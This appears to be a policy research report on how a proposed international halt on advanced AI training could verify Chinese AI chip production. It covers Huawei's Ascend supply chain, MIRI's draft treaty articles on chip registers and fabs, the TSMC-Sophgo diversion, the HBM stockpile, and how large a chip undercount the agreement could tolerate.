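# Verifying China's Domestic AI Chip Production Under a Halt on Advanced AI

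## What a halt would need to know about Chinese chip production

A halt agreement is a proposed treaty that would ban AI training above a set amount of computation and verify compliance. No government has signed one. Researchers who fear that developers will build AI systems they cannot control have published several drafts, most of which depend on governments tracking AI chips (also called accelerators), the packaged processors that do the arithmetic behind large AI models. For years nearly all of these chips came from a few American, Taiwanese and South Korean firms, whose records give a fair picture of who bought what. China is now building an industry that could operate without those firms. A treaty partner would need to establish how many AI chips China holds and how many its factories add, with enough confidence that a rival government would act on the numbers.

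One full draft of a halt agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would rather limit what a model can do, but they limit computation because nobody can predict a model's abilities with confidence before training it. Computation on the scale they would limit requires thousands of expensive, specialized chips. The Chinese lab DeepSeek reported using 2,788,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H800 for its V3 model, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. To finish that work in two months, a lab would need about 1,900 H800s, along with a building, a power supply and a cooling plant.

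Algorithms are much harder to count than chips. An improved training method can be sent by email or carried in a researcher's memory. The draft also restricts some research, but it would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work to check compliance, and these don't produce a count. Better algorithms also make a chip count less useful over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, in three years about 37 chips could do work that takes 1,000 today, so a counting error that hardly mattered at the start could later hide a violation.

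### Stock, flow and hidden capacity

The stock is everything that exists on the day an agreement starts: installed chips, chips in warehouses, and loose parts that a factory could still turn into chips. Scher and colleagues argue that the stock matters even though new production might soon outnumber it, because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. Outside estimates of China's stock vary widely with the definition of an AI chip. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) draws on data that put the world total at 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which 15.7 million have a known corporate owner and another 1.12 million are attributed to China. The market research firm IDC, which included data-center accelerators of every grade, counted roughly 4 million shipped in China in 2025 alone, 1.65 million of them from Chinese vendors,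 according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market*.

The flow is the chips that factories add afterward. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) proposes that firms document every transfer of components along the supply chain, and that inspectors and cameras at each fab (a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers) confirm that its capacity matches the claim and that nobody runs unauthorized production. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this part of the problem technically solvable today because the supply chain is concentrated. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced logic, three firms make high-bandwidth memory (HBM, the stacked memory beside the processor in most leading AI chips), and only the Dutch firm ASML builds extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. That argument does not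 apply to Huawei's newest chips, because a Chinese foundry makes their processors without ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines and a Chinese memory maker is becoming a fourth source of HBM. Koopmanschap and Barten also acknowledge that their analysis does not cover how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

Hidden capacity means chips or factories that a state leaves out of its declarations. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a covert fab cannot make frontier AI chips at present because the work is too complex and the plant too large. Data centers are easier to hide. Satellites reliably detect those that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but detection gets much worse below that size. Even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s might escape notice if a state actively conceals it. These judgments suggest that the more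 likely evasion in China is a known fab that produces more chips than it declares and sends the surplus to many small sites. Smuggled Nvidia chips and computing that Chinese firms rent abroad would be separate gaps in any count.

### From design to server rack

Huawei's Ascend 950DT, due in the last quarter of 2026, goes through every production step where inspectors could count something. Inspectors can't count a design, but Huawei's design sets the ratios of parts to chips that later counts depend on. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, estimates that each Ascend 950 has two logic dies, the pieces of silicon cut from a wafer that do the computing, of about 400 mm² each. The version of the 950DT that Epoch AI expects in 2026 also needs four memory stacks of 24 gigabytes each.

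SMIC, China's leading foundry (a company that manufactures chips designed by other firms), makes the logic dies on its N+3 process, a 7nm-class manufacturing technology. US export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China, so SMIC prints fine features by exposing the same layer several times, which slows production and raises costs.

Testing then shows which dies work, and the share that do is the yield. Defects are spread roughly evenly across a wafer, so a larger die is more likely to contain one, and yield drops exponentially with area. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137 mm² phone die that yields 70 percent. The same defect density would give about 35 percent at 400 mm² and 18 percent at 665 mm², the approximate size of the logic dies in Huawei's previous flagship, the 910C. That probably explains why Huawei shrank them. Actual yields in China are poorly known.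 Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* cites a Bloomberg figure of roughly 20 percent for the largest dies of Cambricon, another Chinese designer, and notes that a manufacturer can sometimes salvage a failed die for a weaker product. Treaty inspectors would therefore need to track rejected dies as closely as shipped ones, because a plant could otherwise report good dies as defective.

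After testing, saws or lasers dice the wafer into separate dies, which are small enough to carry out of a building in a box. HBM is made separately. CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer, and the smaller XMC make it by processing wafers of ordinary memory, thinning them to tens of microns, and stacking the dies with vertical copper connections running through them. Huawei has also found a way around the HBM shortage. The 950PR, the 950DT's sister chip, has the same logic dies but probably uses a slower, more plentiful kind of memory that CXMT already makes in volume. According to *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, Huawei designs the 950's memory in-house and has given few details of how it is produced.

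A packaging plant sets the logic dies and memory stacks on a wired base called an interposer and seals them into one finished chip. Epoch AI names JCET, Tongfu and Huatian as the Chinese firms with long experience in this work, though it does not say which of them handles the Ascend line. Some packages fail at this stage too; for the older 910C, Epoch AI assumes that 80 percent succeed. The count of dies before packaging should agree with the count of chips after it, once inspectors allow for failures.

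Finally, Huawei mounts the chips in servers and links the racks. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend chips across 16 racks, and a successor due in late 2026 will link 8,192. Chips are far easier to find once they are installed this way. The Straits Times reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips at one data center in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make twice that number of 950DTs in 2026.

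Epoch AI assumes that five months pass between the start of a memory wafer and the finished Ascend chip. If every chip took that long, a producer making 1.5 million a year would have more than 600,000 chips' worth of material on its production lines at any time. An opening inventory that listed only finished chips would omit all of this material.

### The other designers

Huawei is the largest of at least a dozen Chinese firms that design AI chips. IDC tracks eleven Chinese chipmakers, and The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026) gives IDC's market share figures for the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (2026) gives the shipment figures for 2025.

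| Designer | Business | Shipments, 2025 | Share of Chinese market, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | Telecoms and electronics; Ascend chips | 812,000 | 28% |
| T-Head | Alibaba's chip unit | 265,000 | 7% |
| Cambricon | AI chip specialist; Siyuan chips | 116,000 | 5% |
| Kunlunxin | Baidu's chip unit | 116,000 | 4% |
| Hygon | General processors and AI chips | 83,000 | 3% |
| MetaX | GPU startup | 66,000 | No separate figure |
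| Iluvatar CoreX | GPU startup | 49,000 | No separate figure |
| Biren, Moore Threads | GPU designers | No separate figure | No separate figure |

Nvidia held 34 percent in the same half-year. That leaves 19 percent, or about 380,000 chips, for all vendors without a published share combined, so a treaty that covered only the best-known vendors would miss many chips. However, the designers share some suppliers. Cambricon, which hoped to deliver 500,000 accelerators in 2026, owns no fab and competes with Huawei for SMIC's wafers, so inspectors at SMIC would see the output of both.

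These shares may be unreliable. IDC reports that Nvidia shipped 678,000 accelerators in China between January and June, while Tom's Hardware states that the company officially shipped no new ones in that period and quotes its chief executive, Jensen Huang, putting its market share at zero. IDC did not specify which Nvidia products it had counted or whether they included smuggled ones. Forecasts for 2026 also differ. The research firm TrendForce expects Chinese suppliers to take nearly 90 percent of the high-end market, and DIGITIMES expects them to ship 2.12 million high-end accelerators. Market analysts disagree even about imported chips, for which the seller keeps accounts, so their figures for domestic chips can hardly settle a treaty dispute.

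### What foreign records show, and where they stop

When a chip or its parts cross a border, someone outside China usually records it. A US export license names the buyer, the product and the quantity. TSMC knows how many wafers it made for each customer, and the Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix know how much memory they sold and to whom. Scher and colleagues propose that inspectors gather several years of these sales records and compare them with what each country declares.

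Even these records are incomplete. Nvidia disclosed more than $9 billion of sales to China for the year to October 2023, but that sum included other products, and CSIS could not find a precise number of AI chips sold. TSMC recorded the wafers that Huawei obtained in 2024, but under the name of an intermediary, Sophgo. To track memory that reaches China through middlemen, analysts look for unexplained jumps in the monthly revenue of two Samsung distributors, a method that Epoch AI itself calls highly speculative.

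An all-Chinese chip leaves little to trace. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. (IDC counted 572,000 shipped in the first half, so the second would have to bring about 930,000.) About 510,000 of the total would contain foreign memory, either stockpiled or smuggled. The other 990,000, two-thirds of the total, would use memory that Chinese firms can supply, and no foreign seller has an invoice for those whose logic dies and packaging are also Chinese. Epoch AI also expects the stockpile of foreign memory to run out in 2026, which would leave smuggled memory as the main foreign component still to trace.

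Foreign toolmakers will still have some information about China's chip production. Besi, a Dutch maker of machines that bond dies together, reports its revenue from China every quarter, and China's share of its sales rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent by the fourth quarter. But EV Group, which makes a related machine, is private and publishes no accounts. Most bonding tools also fall outside US export controls, so their sales don't necessarily leave a license record. Tool sales can help estimate how much a factory might be able to make, but they don't show how much it actually made.

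Some evidence remains available inside China. Chinese chip designers that are listed on a stock exchange, or preparing to list, must describe their inventories. 陳's 2025 survey of such disclosures, *中國國產AI晶片爆發！寒武紀、海光瘋狂囤貨 備戰全球供應鏈大動盪*, reports that MetaX held HBM worth 123 million yuan early that year, almost two-thirds of its raw materials by value. Huawei has no listed shares, so it does not have to make these disclosures. Scher and colleagues include Huawei among the manufacturers whose sales records inspectors should obtain, and those would be the right records to request. But unlike TSMC and Samsung, which keep their records outside China, Huawei, SMIC and CXMT answer to the government whose declaration their records would have to confirm.

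### Adding unlike chips together

A treaty that counted units would treat weak and strong chips alike. The usual solution is to count in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing capacity of an Nvidia H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022. Scher and colleagues define this capacity as 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. To compare chips that work at different precisions, they can be scored by total processing performance, which multiplies trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the numbers. The H100 scores 989 × 16 = 15,824. Epoch AI converts chips to H100-equivalents using 8-bit operations where a chip supports them. The H100 performs 1,979 trillion of these per second and the Ascend 950DT about 1,000 trillion, so one 950DT equals about 0.51 H100-equivalents.

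Given the mix of models Epoch AI expects in 2026, Huawei's 1.5 million chips come to 880,000 H100-equivalents, or about 0.59 each. The draft agreement would put any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents under monitoring, which is about 27 average Ascends, or about 32 if all of them are 950s. The draft also limits memory, and a cluster of Ascends would reach that limit sooner, because 16 H100s carry 1,280 gigabytes, as much as ten Ascends with 128 gigabytes each.

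These numbers are tiny compared with a year's output. An undercount of one percent would miss 15,000 chips, or 8,800 H100-equivalents, which could fit in a single data center too small for satellites to detect reliably. Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen H100s would need two years to complete a training run at the draft's upper limit. On the same assumptions, the uncounted chips could complete it in under two days. Real Ascends would be slower, because the H100-equivalent measure ignores the links between chips and also software, where Huawei is weak. Epoch AI notes that when DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascends, it could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on hand, and went back to Nvidia. But even at a tenth of the assumed efficiency, the uncounted chips could complete the forbidden run in about two weeks.

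## A draft halt agreement and its rules for chip factories

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published its draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, in November 2025. Two of its fifteen articles deal directly with counting chips. Article V covers existing chips, and Article VI covers the factories that make new ones. Both support a limit on training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a chip performs. The draft would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban would have covered the training run for DeepSeek's V3 model, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

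The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, of which they would be the only initial members. A Coalition Technical Body would collect declarations and coordinate inspections. The Council would act only by consensus, and either government could veto the Technical Body's decisions, so China would have a say in how inspectors treat its own factories.

### Article V and the chips that exist

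Article V applies to clusters above 16 H100-equivalents. Chips stored in the same place count as a cluster even if they aren't running or wired together, so a warehouse of finished Ascends would count. The draft names Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 as an example of a covered cluster.

Each country would have 120 days to find these clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a register. The register would list each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and the links between them. The country would update it at least every 90 days. Inspectors would need physical access to every site, and the draft suggests that each site should be within 12 hours' travel of an airport with scheduled international flights. Anyone planning to move chips would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval. Broken chips would stay on the register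 and count as working until the Technical Body certified their destruction.

The draft's appendix makes the 120-day deadline look optimistic. Scher and colleagues expect monitoring to cover clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. They allow two years for clusters between 16 and 100. They defend this order by arguing that a few large facilities hold most of the world's chips, so most chips come under control quickly.

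That reasoning covers finished chips but not parts. Countries would not have to list memory stacks in the register, and it is unclear whether a loose logic die counts as an AI chip. A country could submit a complete register and still own the parts for many more chips. The register would also go out of date quickly, because at the rate Epoch AI expects for 2026, Huawei would finish about 370,000 Ascends in the 90 days between updates. Keeping it accurate would depend on what inspectors see at the factories.

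### Article VI and the factories

Under Article VI, the Technical Body would coordinate monitoring of every facility that produces AI chips or could produce them. Monitoring would run from the fabrication of logic dies and HBM, through testing, packaging and server assembly, to the chip's installation in a declared facility. Scher and colleagues leave the monitoring methods and the exact definition of a production facility to a future annex. In China, a broad definition could include fabs well behind SMIC's best lines, because the draft treats AI chips as a subset of all chips made on a 28-nanometer process or better.

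A factory where monitoring is not feasible or not yet in place must stop making AI chips until the Technical Body accepts the monitoring arrangements. Article VI has no grace period, so on a literal reading SMIC would have to stop work on Ascend wafers on the first day, with months of half-finished material still on its lines. The United States could keep production shut down by vetoing the Technical Body's acceptance, and China could veto a finding that a particular plant should be monitored. The draft does not specify what happens to a plant while the two governments disagree about it.

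The Council could also cap each year's total production. The cap is meant to prevent breakout, in which a country builds up so much capacity that it could leave the agreement and train a forbidden model before anyone could stop it. It would leave room to replace aging chips and expand modestly for approved uses. Inspectors would still need a reliable count of total production to know whether a country had stayed under the cap.

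The rules for chipmaking equipment are stricter than those for chips, because a chip is useful for a few years while a production line can make chips for much longer. Members could normally expect approval to sell chips to one another, but selling equipment for making AI chips would require consent from both Washington and Beijing, even if the buyer and seller were in the same country. A Chinese toolmaker would need American agreement to deliver an etching machine to SMIC for Ascend production. The draft would not restrict the sale if SMIC bought the same machine to make smartphone chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that some manufacturing processes are used for both kinds of chip, so the annex would have to cover dual-use machines or the rule would be easy to evade.

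If the United States suspected that China had an undeclared factory, it could request a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspect site at short notice. China would have to open the site within 24 hours of the Council's decision. But the Council must approve each inspection by consensus, so China could block any inspection on its territory. American intelligence agencies would still receive everything the Technical Body learned, because the draft forbids the Body to withhold information from either government. SMIC's production data would therefore go to the US government, whose export controls restrict the company.

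Scher and colleagues also describe a ban on all new AI chips as a fallback in case governments cannot monitor production or prevent smuggling. This would give up the benefits that new chips could bring in permitted uses, but it would make inspection simpler. Inspectors could prove a violation by finding one newly made Ascend die, instead of having to reconcile totals from several plants as they would under a cap. They would still need access to the fabs, because SMIC could go on making other chips on the same lines.

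### Does the supply-chain argument hold for China?

The draft's case for Article VI rests on the chip supply chain's concentration, described earlier, in TSMC, ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines and a few memory makers. Scher and colleagues add that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips and that most use versions of TSMC's five-nanometer process, which probably only two or three plants can run. They conclude that this supply chain would be relatively easy to monitor and hard to copy in secret. They acknowledge that China has an emerging supply chain that already produces some notable AI chips. They still consider monitoring quite feasible, but they do not work through the Chinese case.

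Part of the argument applies to China, because its chip supply chain is also concentrated, with one main foundry, two HBM makers and three experienced packaging firms. Inspectors could cover that many companies, although any fabs that Huawei runs for itself would add to the list. The draft cites the monitoring of missile factories under a 1987 treaty as a precedent, with the caveat that a chip's function is harder to judge from the outside than a missile's.

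The independence of the suppliers does not carry over to China's domestic chip production. TSMC, ASML and the Korean memory makers keep records outside China and can stop supplying a country that cheats. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on this kind of control when they argue that, in the worst case, governments could halt production of new chips altogether. Shutting down SMIC would be no harder technically than shutting down TSMC, but the order would have to come from Beijing, even if Beijing was the one that had cheated.

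Tracking EUV machines does not help count Ascends either, because SMIC does not use them. Inspectors who found no EUV machine in a Chinese building would still not know whether it made Ascend dies. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that tracking critical equipment such as EUV machines would probably prevent covert chip production for years. That forecast depends on whether another way of making the chips becomes viable, and SMIC's N+3 process looks like one.

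It may also become harder to tell AI chips from other chips. Scher and colleagues would identify them mainly by their large amounts of HBM and by specialized circuits for matrix multiplication, the main operation in AI training. Huawei's 950PR probably doesn't use HBM, so inspectors who watched only HBM production lines would miss its memory. They would have to track a far more common kind of memory or rely on the logic dies. They could still identify those dies by their matrix circuits if they could examine the design or the silicon.

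A secret Chinese fab is unlikely for now, since even a fab without EUV machines is large and complex. But SMIC has shown that Chinese engineers can do without these machines, which only ASML sells, so being unable to buy them would no longer stop a covert project. Koopmanschap and Barten expect secret fabs to become feasible as the computation needed for a dangerous model falls, since simpler chips would then be enough. Even then, they argue, a fab would be easier to find than the small data centers it supplied.

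Because chip production is concentrated, inspectors inside China could watch the important plants. This concentration is much weaker evidence that outsiders could get a reliable count without China's cooperation.

### What other proposals ask of fabs

Koopmanschap and Barten compare the MIRI draft with seven other proposals and sort their measures by whether they keep monitored chips from being misused, bring new chips under control, or find hidden ones. They find that the proposals focus mainly on misuse of monitored chips. Seven of the eight include a registry of chip locations and six would track production, but only three call for fab inspections. The comparison does not list the MIRI draft among those three, probably because Article VI leaves its methods to the annex. Only the MIRI draft and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, would cap production.

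The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's 2025 report, *Verification for International AI Governance*, is one of the three. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it combines fab inspections with production tracking and a chip registry, but does not cap output. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, an earlier MIRI report, is another. It proposes that governments register the important production sites, in addition to using the inspectors and cameras described earlier. It counts fewer than 20 facilities that fabricate cutting-edge AI chips. It also suggests that rival governments could examine each other's chip designs and test finished chips to confirm that manufacturers had built in any security features the agreement required.

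Koopmanschap and Barten expect the supply chain to stay concentrated in the coming years, but China is already duplicating much of it. They also reason that if no new chips escape monitoring, governments need to search for hidden data centers only once, when the agreement starts. If a Chinese fab secretly diverted a small share of its output every month, governments would have to keep searching.

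Their conclusion that governments can control new production also covers only technical feasibility. It leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which they acknowledge could defeat an agreement before any technical limit does. They do not examine how other governments would respond to a violation. In China, sovereignty is the central difficulty, because nobody can inspect SMIC unless Beijing allows it.

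### How large an error could the agreement tolerate?

The smaller the training run that an agreement forbids, the more accurate its chip count has to be. A one percent undercount of Huawei's 2026 output, as noted earlier, would miss 8,800 H100-equivalents. Suppose that training uses 40 percent of their rated 16-bit capacity, a share known as utilization. Together they would perform:

8,800 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.40 ≈ 3.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second

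At that speed they would reach the banned 10²⁴ FLOP in about 3.3 days. This is longer than the earlier estimate of under two days because Scher and colleagues assume faster 8-bit arithmetic and 50 percent utilization. The draft also sets a lower limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of existing models, which the same chips would pass in eight hours.

DeepSeek's experience suggests that 40 percent is somewhat high but reasonable. The chip-hours it reported for V3 equal roughly 30 percent of the 16-bit rating, if an H800 is rated like an H100. At 30 percent, the uncounted chips would need 4.4 days. Ascends would probably do worse, given the trouble DeepSeek had with them. At 20 percent they would need almost a week, and at 10 percent about 13 days.

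The calculation also assumes that Epoch AI's forecast is right and that Ascends, like H100s, run half as fast in 16-bit as in 8-bit arithmetic. It covers only Huawei, so one percent of all Chinese production would be larger.

How much error is tolerable depends heavily on where the agreement sets its ceiling. Koopmanschap and Barten list the ceilings in the other proposals. Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban training above 10²⁵ FLOP, while Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* set the limit at 10²⁷ FLOP. The table shows how long the uncounted chips from one year of Ascend production would take to reach each ceiling at 40 percent utilization.

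| Share uncounted | H100-equivalents | Ascend chips | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 88 | 150 | 11 months | 9 years | 910 years |
| 0.1% | 880 | 1,500 | 33 days | 11 months | 91 years |
| 1% | 8,800 | 15,000 | 3.3 days | 33 days | 9 years |
| 10% | 88,000 | 150,000 | 8 hours | 3.3 days | 11 months |

Under a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP, a one percent error would hardly matter at first, but training runs could be more than 300 times the size of DeepSeek-V3's. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit out of caution about what models can do and how fast algorithms improve, but a low limit makes counting much harder.

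*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* offers another standard: verification should make cheating several orders of magnitude harder, for example by making a forbidden run take more than 100 times as long. A one percent undercount nearly meets this standard. Huawei's entire 2026 output could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 48 minutes, and one percent of it would take 100 times as long, which is still only 3.3 days. A relative standard therefore gives little assurance when production is this large.

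For the forbidden run to take a full year, no more than about 80 H100-equivalents could go undetected, or roughly 140 Ascends out of 1.5 million. A factory count is unlikely to be that exact, because some packages fail during assembly and a tiny error in the scrap records would be enough to hide 140 chips. A production count therefore could not enforce the draft's ceiling by itself. It could limit how much hidden computing power China might accumulate, but other methods would have to find the chips it missed.

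### What a hidden cluster would need

A more practical target would be to keep the missing chips below roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, the amount that satellites can reliably find in one place. If the count missed one percent of Huawei's production each year and production stayed level, the missing chips would reach that number in about 14 months. The satellite estimate, which Koopmanschap and Barten adopt, is based on a single study. In that study, an automated classifier of satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller data centers.

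Cooling would be the hardest thing to hide at a single large site. Servers for 10,000 H100s fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters, but they give off around 10 megawatts of heat, and removing that heat takes large chillers or rows of cooling towers. In the United States, only 3 percent of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so one on a much smaller building would stand out, though the figures for China could differ. A cluster of Ascends would probably be easier to spot than an H100 cluster of the same capacity, because it would need more chips. Fifteen thousand Ascends would pass 10 megawatts if each used more than about 670 watts, including its share of the servers and cooling, and an H100 uses 700 watts without counting those.

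Electricity records would reveal less. Koopmanschap and Barten note that smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and fabs also draw large amounts of power around the clock. If a cluster were on the grounds of a chip factory, its power use might be hard to distinguish from the factory's own, although inspectors would already be visiting the site.

The missing chips would also leave gaps in the factory records. If the chips were all 950DTs, 8,800 H100-equivalents would be about 17,000 chips, containing some 34,500 logic dies and 69,000 memory stacks. To hide the gaps, SMIC, the memory maker and the packaging plant would all need false records that agreed with one another. The technicians who installed the servers and the researchers who ran them would also have to keep quiet. Scher and colleagues propose offering asylum and legal protection to anyone who reports hidden chips, and they consider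 informants useful even against secret state projects.

A government could avoid much of the physical exposure by dividing the chips among smaller sites. A data center with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that distributed training could let several sites work as one, and the draft would ban research on such methods. But the draft's ceiling is so low that the sites would not need to work together. One site with 1,000 H100-equivalents could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 29 days at 40 percent utilization, or in four months at 10 percent. A one percent undercount would miss enough chips to fill eight such sites.

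## Huawei's stockpile of foreign dies and memory

Huawei built most of its AI chips in 2024 and 2025 from parts it had bought abroad and stored. The logic dies came mainly from TSMC and the memory mainly from Samsung. Because both suppliers recorded what they sold, the stockpile is the best-documented part of China's chip inventory. Even so, estimates of the number of dies alone differ by almost a million, and outsiders can only infer how many parts are left.

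### How TSMC's dies reached Huawei

US restrictions cut Huawei off from TSMC in September 2020. Four years later TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to study them, bought a Huawei accelerator card and found a TSMC die inside its Ascend 910B processor. Most observers had assumed SMIC made the 910B, according to heise online's *Surprise*. A Taiwanese official quoted in Fortune's *TSMC cuts off a customer that was secretly funneling chips to Huawei* (2024) said that TSMC learned on October 11, 2024 that a customer's chips had been diverted to Huawei, stopped shipping to that customer and alerted the American and Taiwanese authorities. Reuters' sources identified the customer as Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer affiliated with Bitmain, which makes cryptocurrency mining machines, in a report carried by Taipei Times (2024).

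Sophgo said it had never done business with Huawei and gave TSMC an investigation report to prove it. Huawei said it had produced nothing through TSMC since the 2020 rules took effect, and denied having launched the 910B. TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020. That may well have matched TSMC's own records, which listed the buyer as Sophgo, an established client.

In November 2024 the US Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping 7nm or more advanced chips to China if they could be used for AI. In January 2025 it added Sophgo to the restricted trade list that includes Huawei and issued a rule for foundries. The law firm WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) explains that foundries must now investigate the chip designers they supply and report on them. Future records should therefore contain more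 information about the real buyers. CSIS warns that an approved designer could still be tempted to pass chips on to Huawei.

Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more (Claims Journal, 2025). Later accounts that treat the fine as settled are probably wrong. In February 2026 the department fined the toolmaker Applied Materials about $252 million, which Mondaq's *Applied Materials Enforcement Action* calls the second-highest penalty its export control bureau had ever imposed in a stand-alone case. The bureau had fined the disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million in 2023, so a billion-dollar fine on TSMC would have made the Applied Materials penalty the third-highest.

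The number of dies is also uncertain. In autumn 2024 SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, wrote that Huawei had obtained thousands of wafers through Sophgo and other designers, a low volume compared with SMIC's production of the 910B. The firm had reversed this view by April 2025, when *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) put the total at 2.9 million dies and concluded that TSMC had made the vast majority of the dies in both the 910B and its successor, the 910C. RAND researcher Lennart Heim told Reuters the number was nearly 3 million, while government officials told CSIS it was more than 2 million. CSIS estimates that about 80 of these dies fit on a wafer, so 2.9 million would have taken at least 36,000 wafers.

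Patel, Nishball and Xie value the wafers at about $500 million. This fits the reported penalty, since the law allows a fine of up to twice the value of the sales, but the match is little evidence for the estimate if one number was derived from the other. Patel said in ChinaTalk's *Dylan Breaks Huawei and Tariffs Right* that he had not been able to validate the sum personally, but TSMC's invoices would confirm or correct it.

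### What a teardown can establish

Teardown analysts remove a chip's packaging, grind down the silicon layer by layer, measure the smallest features and compare them with those of chips whose origin they know. TechInsights used such methods to attribute Huawei's Kirin 9000S phone processor to SMIC and the 910B's die to TSMC. According to Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025), TechInsights later found TSMC dies in several samples of the 910C too, along with older-generation memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

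Markings on a chip's package sometimes show when it was packaged, but the die inside could be older. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's 5nm Kirin 9006C laptop chip was reportedly produced by TSMC* reports that the processor in a laptop Huawei introduced in late 2023 had a package code pointing to the 35th week of 2020, about two weeks before TSMC had to stop supplying Huawei. Measurements of the die matched TSMC's 5nm process, although some observers had taken the chip as a sign of a breakthrough at SMIC. For a 910C packaged in 2025, inspectors could not tell from a similar code whether the die was made that year or had been in storage since before the ban.

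Notebookcheck reported that TSMC responded to the 910C findings by saying the die was the one TechInsights had analyzed in October 2024, not one made more recently. Physical examination could confirm that the design was the same, but the date of manufacture would have to come from TSMC's records. The 910B teardown also left the origin of its TSMC die unclear, and heise online listed three possible explanations: Huawei had stored it since 2020, TSMC was still supplying Huawei directly or through another company, or SMIC had learned to copy TSMC's process very closely. Investigators identified Sophgo only because its orders matched the die.

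A teardown also can't show how many chips exist. Patel, Nishball and Xie write that the US government, TechInsights and others had obtained 910Bs and 910Cs and that every one contained TSMC dies. Even if ten chips bought at random all had TSMC dies, SMIC could still have made a quarter of the total, because a sample of that size would miss SMIC's dies about 6 percent of the time. Real samples aren't random, since analysts take what they can get and several chips may come from one batch. Getting more samples could become harder now that Beijing has penalized TechInsights.

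Teardowns are most useful when combined with a supplier's order records. The teardown identifies the design, and the supplier can then search its orders for that design and add up the wafers. Heim's figure is a count of this kind, covering chips that matched the design Sophgo had ordered. Even if an intermediary hides the buyer's name, the foundry still has the design because it needs it to make the chips.

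### The memory stockpile

Huawei had months of warning before it lost access to foreign high-bandwidth memory. Bloomberg reported in August 2024 that Washington planned to restrict sales to China, but the government did not announce the rule until December 2 and gave companies until December 31 to comply. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) estimates that Samsung sent China 11.4 million memory stacks in total, 7 million of them in those last weeks, and that all suppliers together sent about 13 million.

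Epoch AI describes the stockpile as more than 10 million memory stacks, enough for 1 to 2 million Ascend chips. The range is wide partly because a 910B uses four of these 16-gigabyte stacks and a 910C uses eight. At eight per chip, 13 million stacks would have been enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs if every stack had gone into a working chip.

Some memory arrived after the deadline inside other chips. The ban covered loose memory stacks but allowed chips that contained them, as long as the chips' computing power stayed below a limit. Patel, Nishball and Xie allege that the distributor CoAsia supplied Samsung memory to the design company Faraday, which had it packaged next to a cheap logic die and shipped to China. Buyers there could heat the package and remove the memory. The analysts believe weak, low-temperature solder made this easy. They later wrote that the trade appeared to have stopped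 after they exposed it, though other routes might exist. Samsung's books would include these stacks, but a Chinese customs record might list them only as chips with little computing power.

### What an opening inventory would have to list

Under a halt agreement, a country would begin by declaring a baseline inventory. Huawei's part of it would have to cover finished chips, unfinished wafers, loose dies, memory stacks, and packages waiting for testing or sale. All of these can be stored for years, as the laptop processor was. TSMC last shipped dies to Sophgo in October 2024, but Patel, Kourabi and colleagues expected Huawei to still be using them well into 2026.

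Inspectors would then have to work out how many chips the parts could make. A 910C needs two logic dies and eight memory stacks, so the scarcer part sets the limit:

possible 910Cs = packaging success rate × the smaller of (dies ÷ 2) and (stacks ÷ 8)

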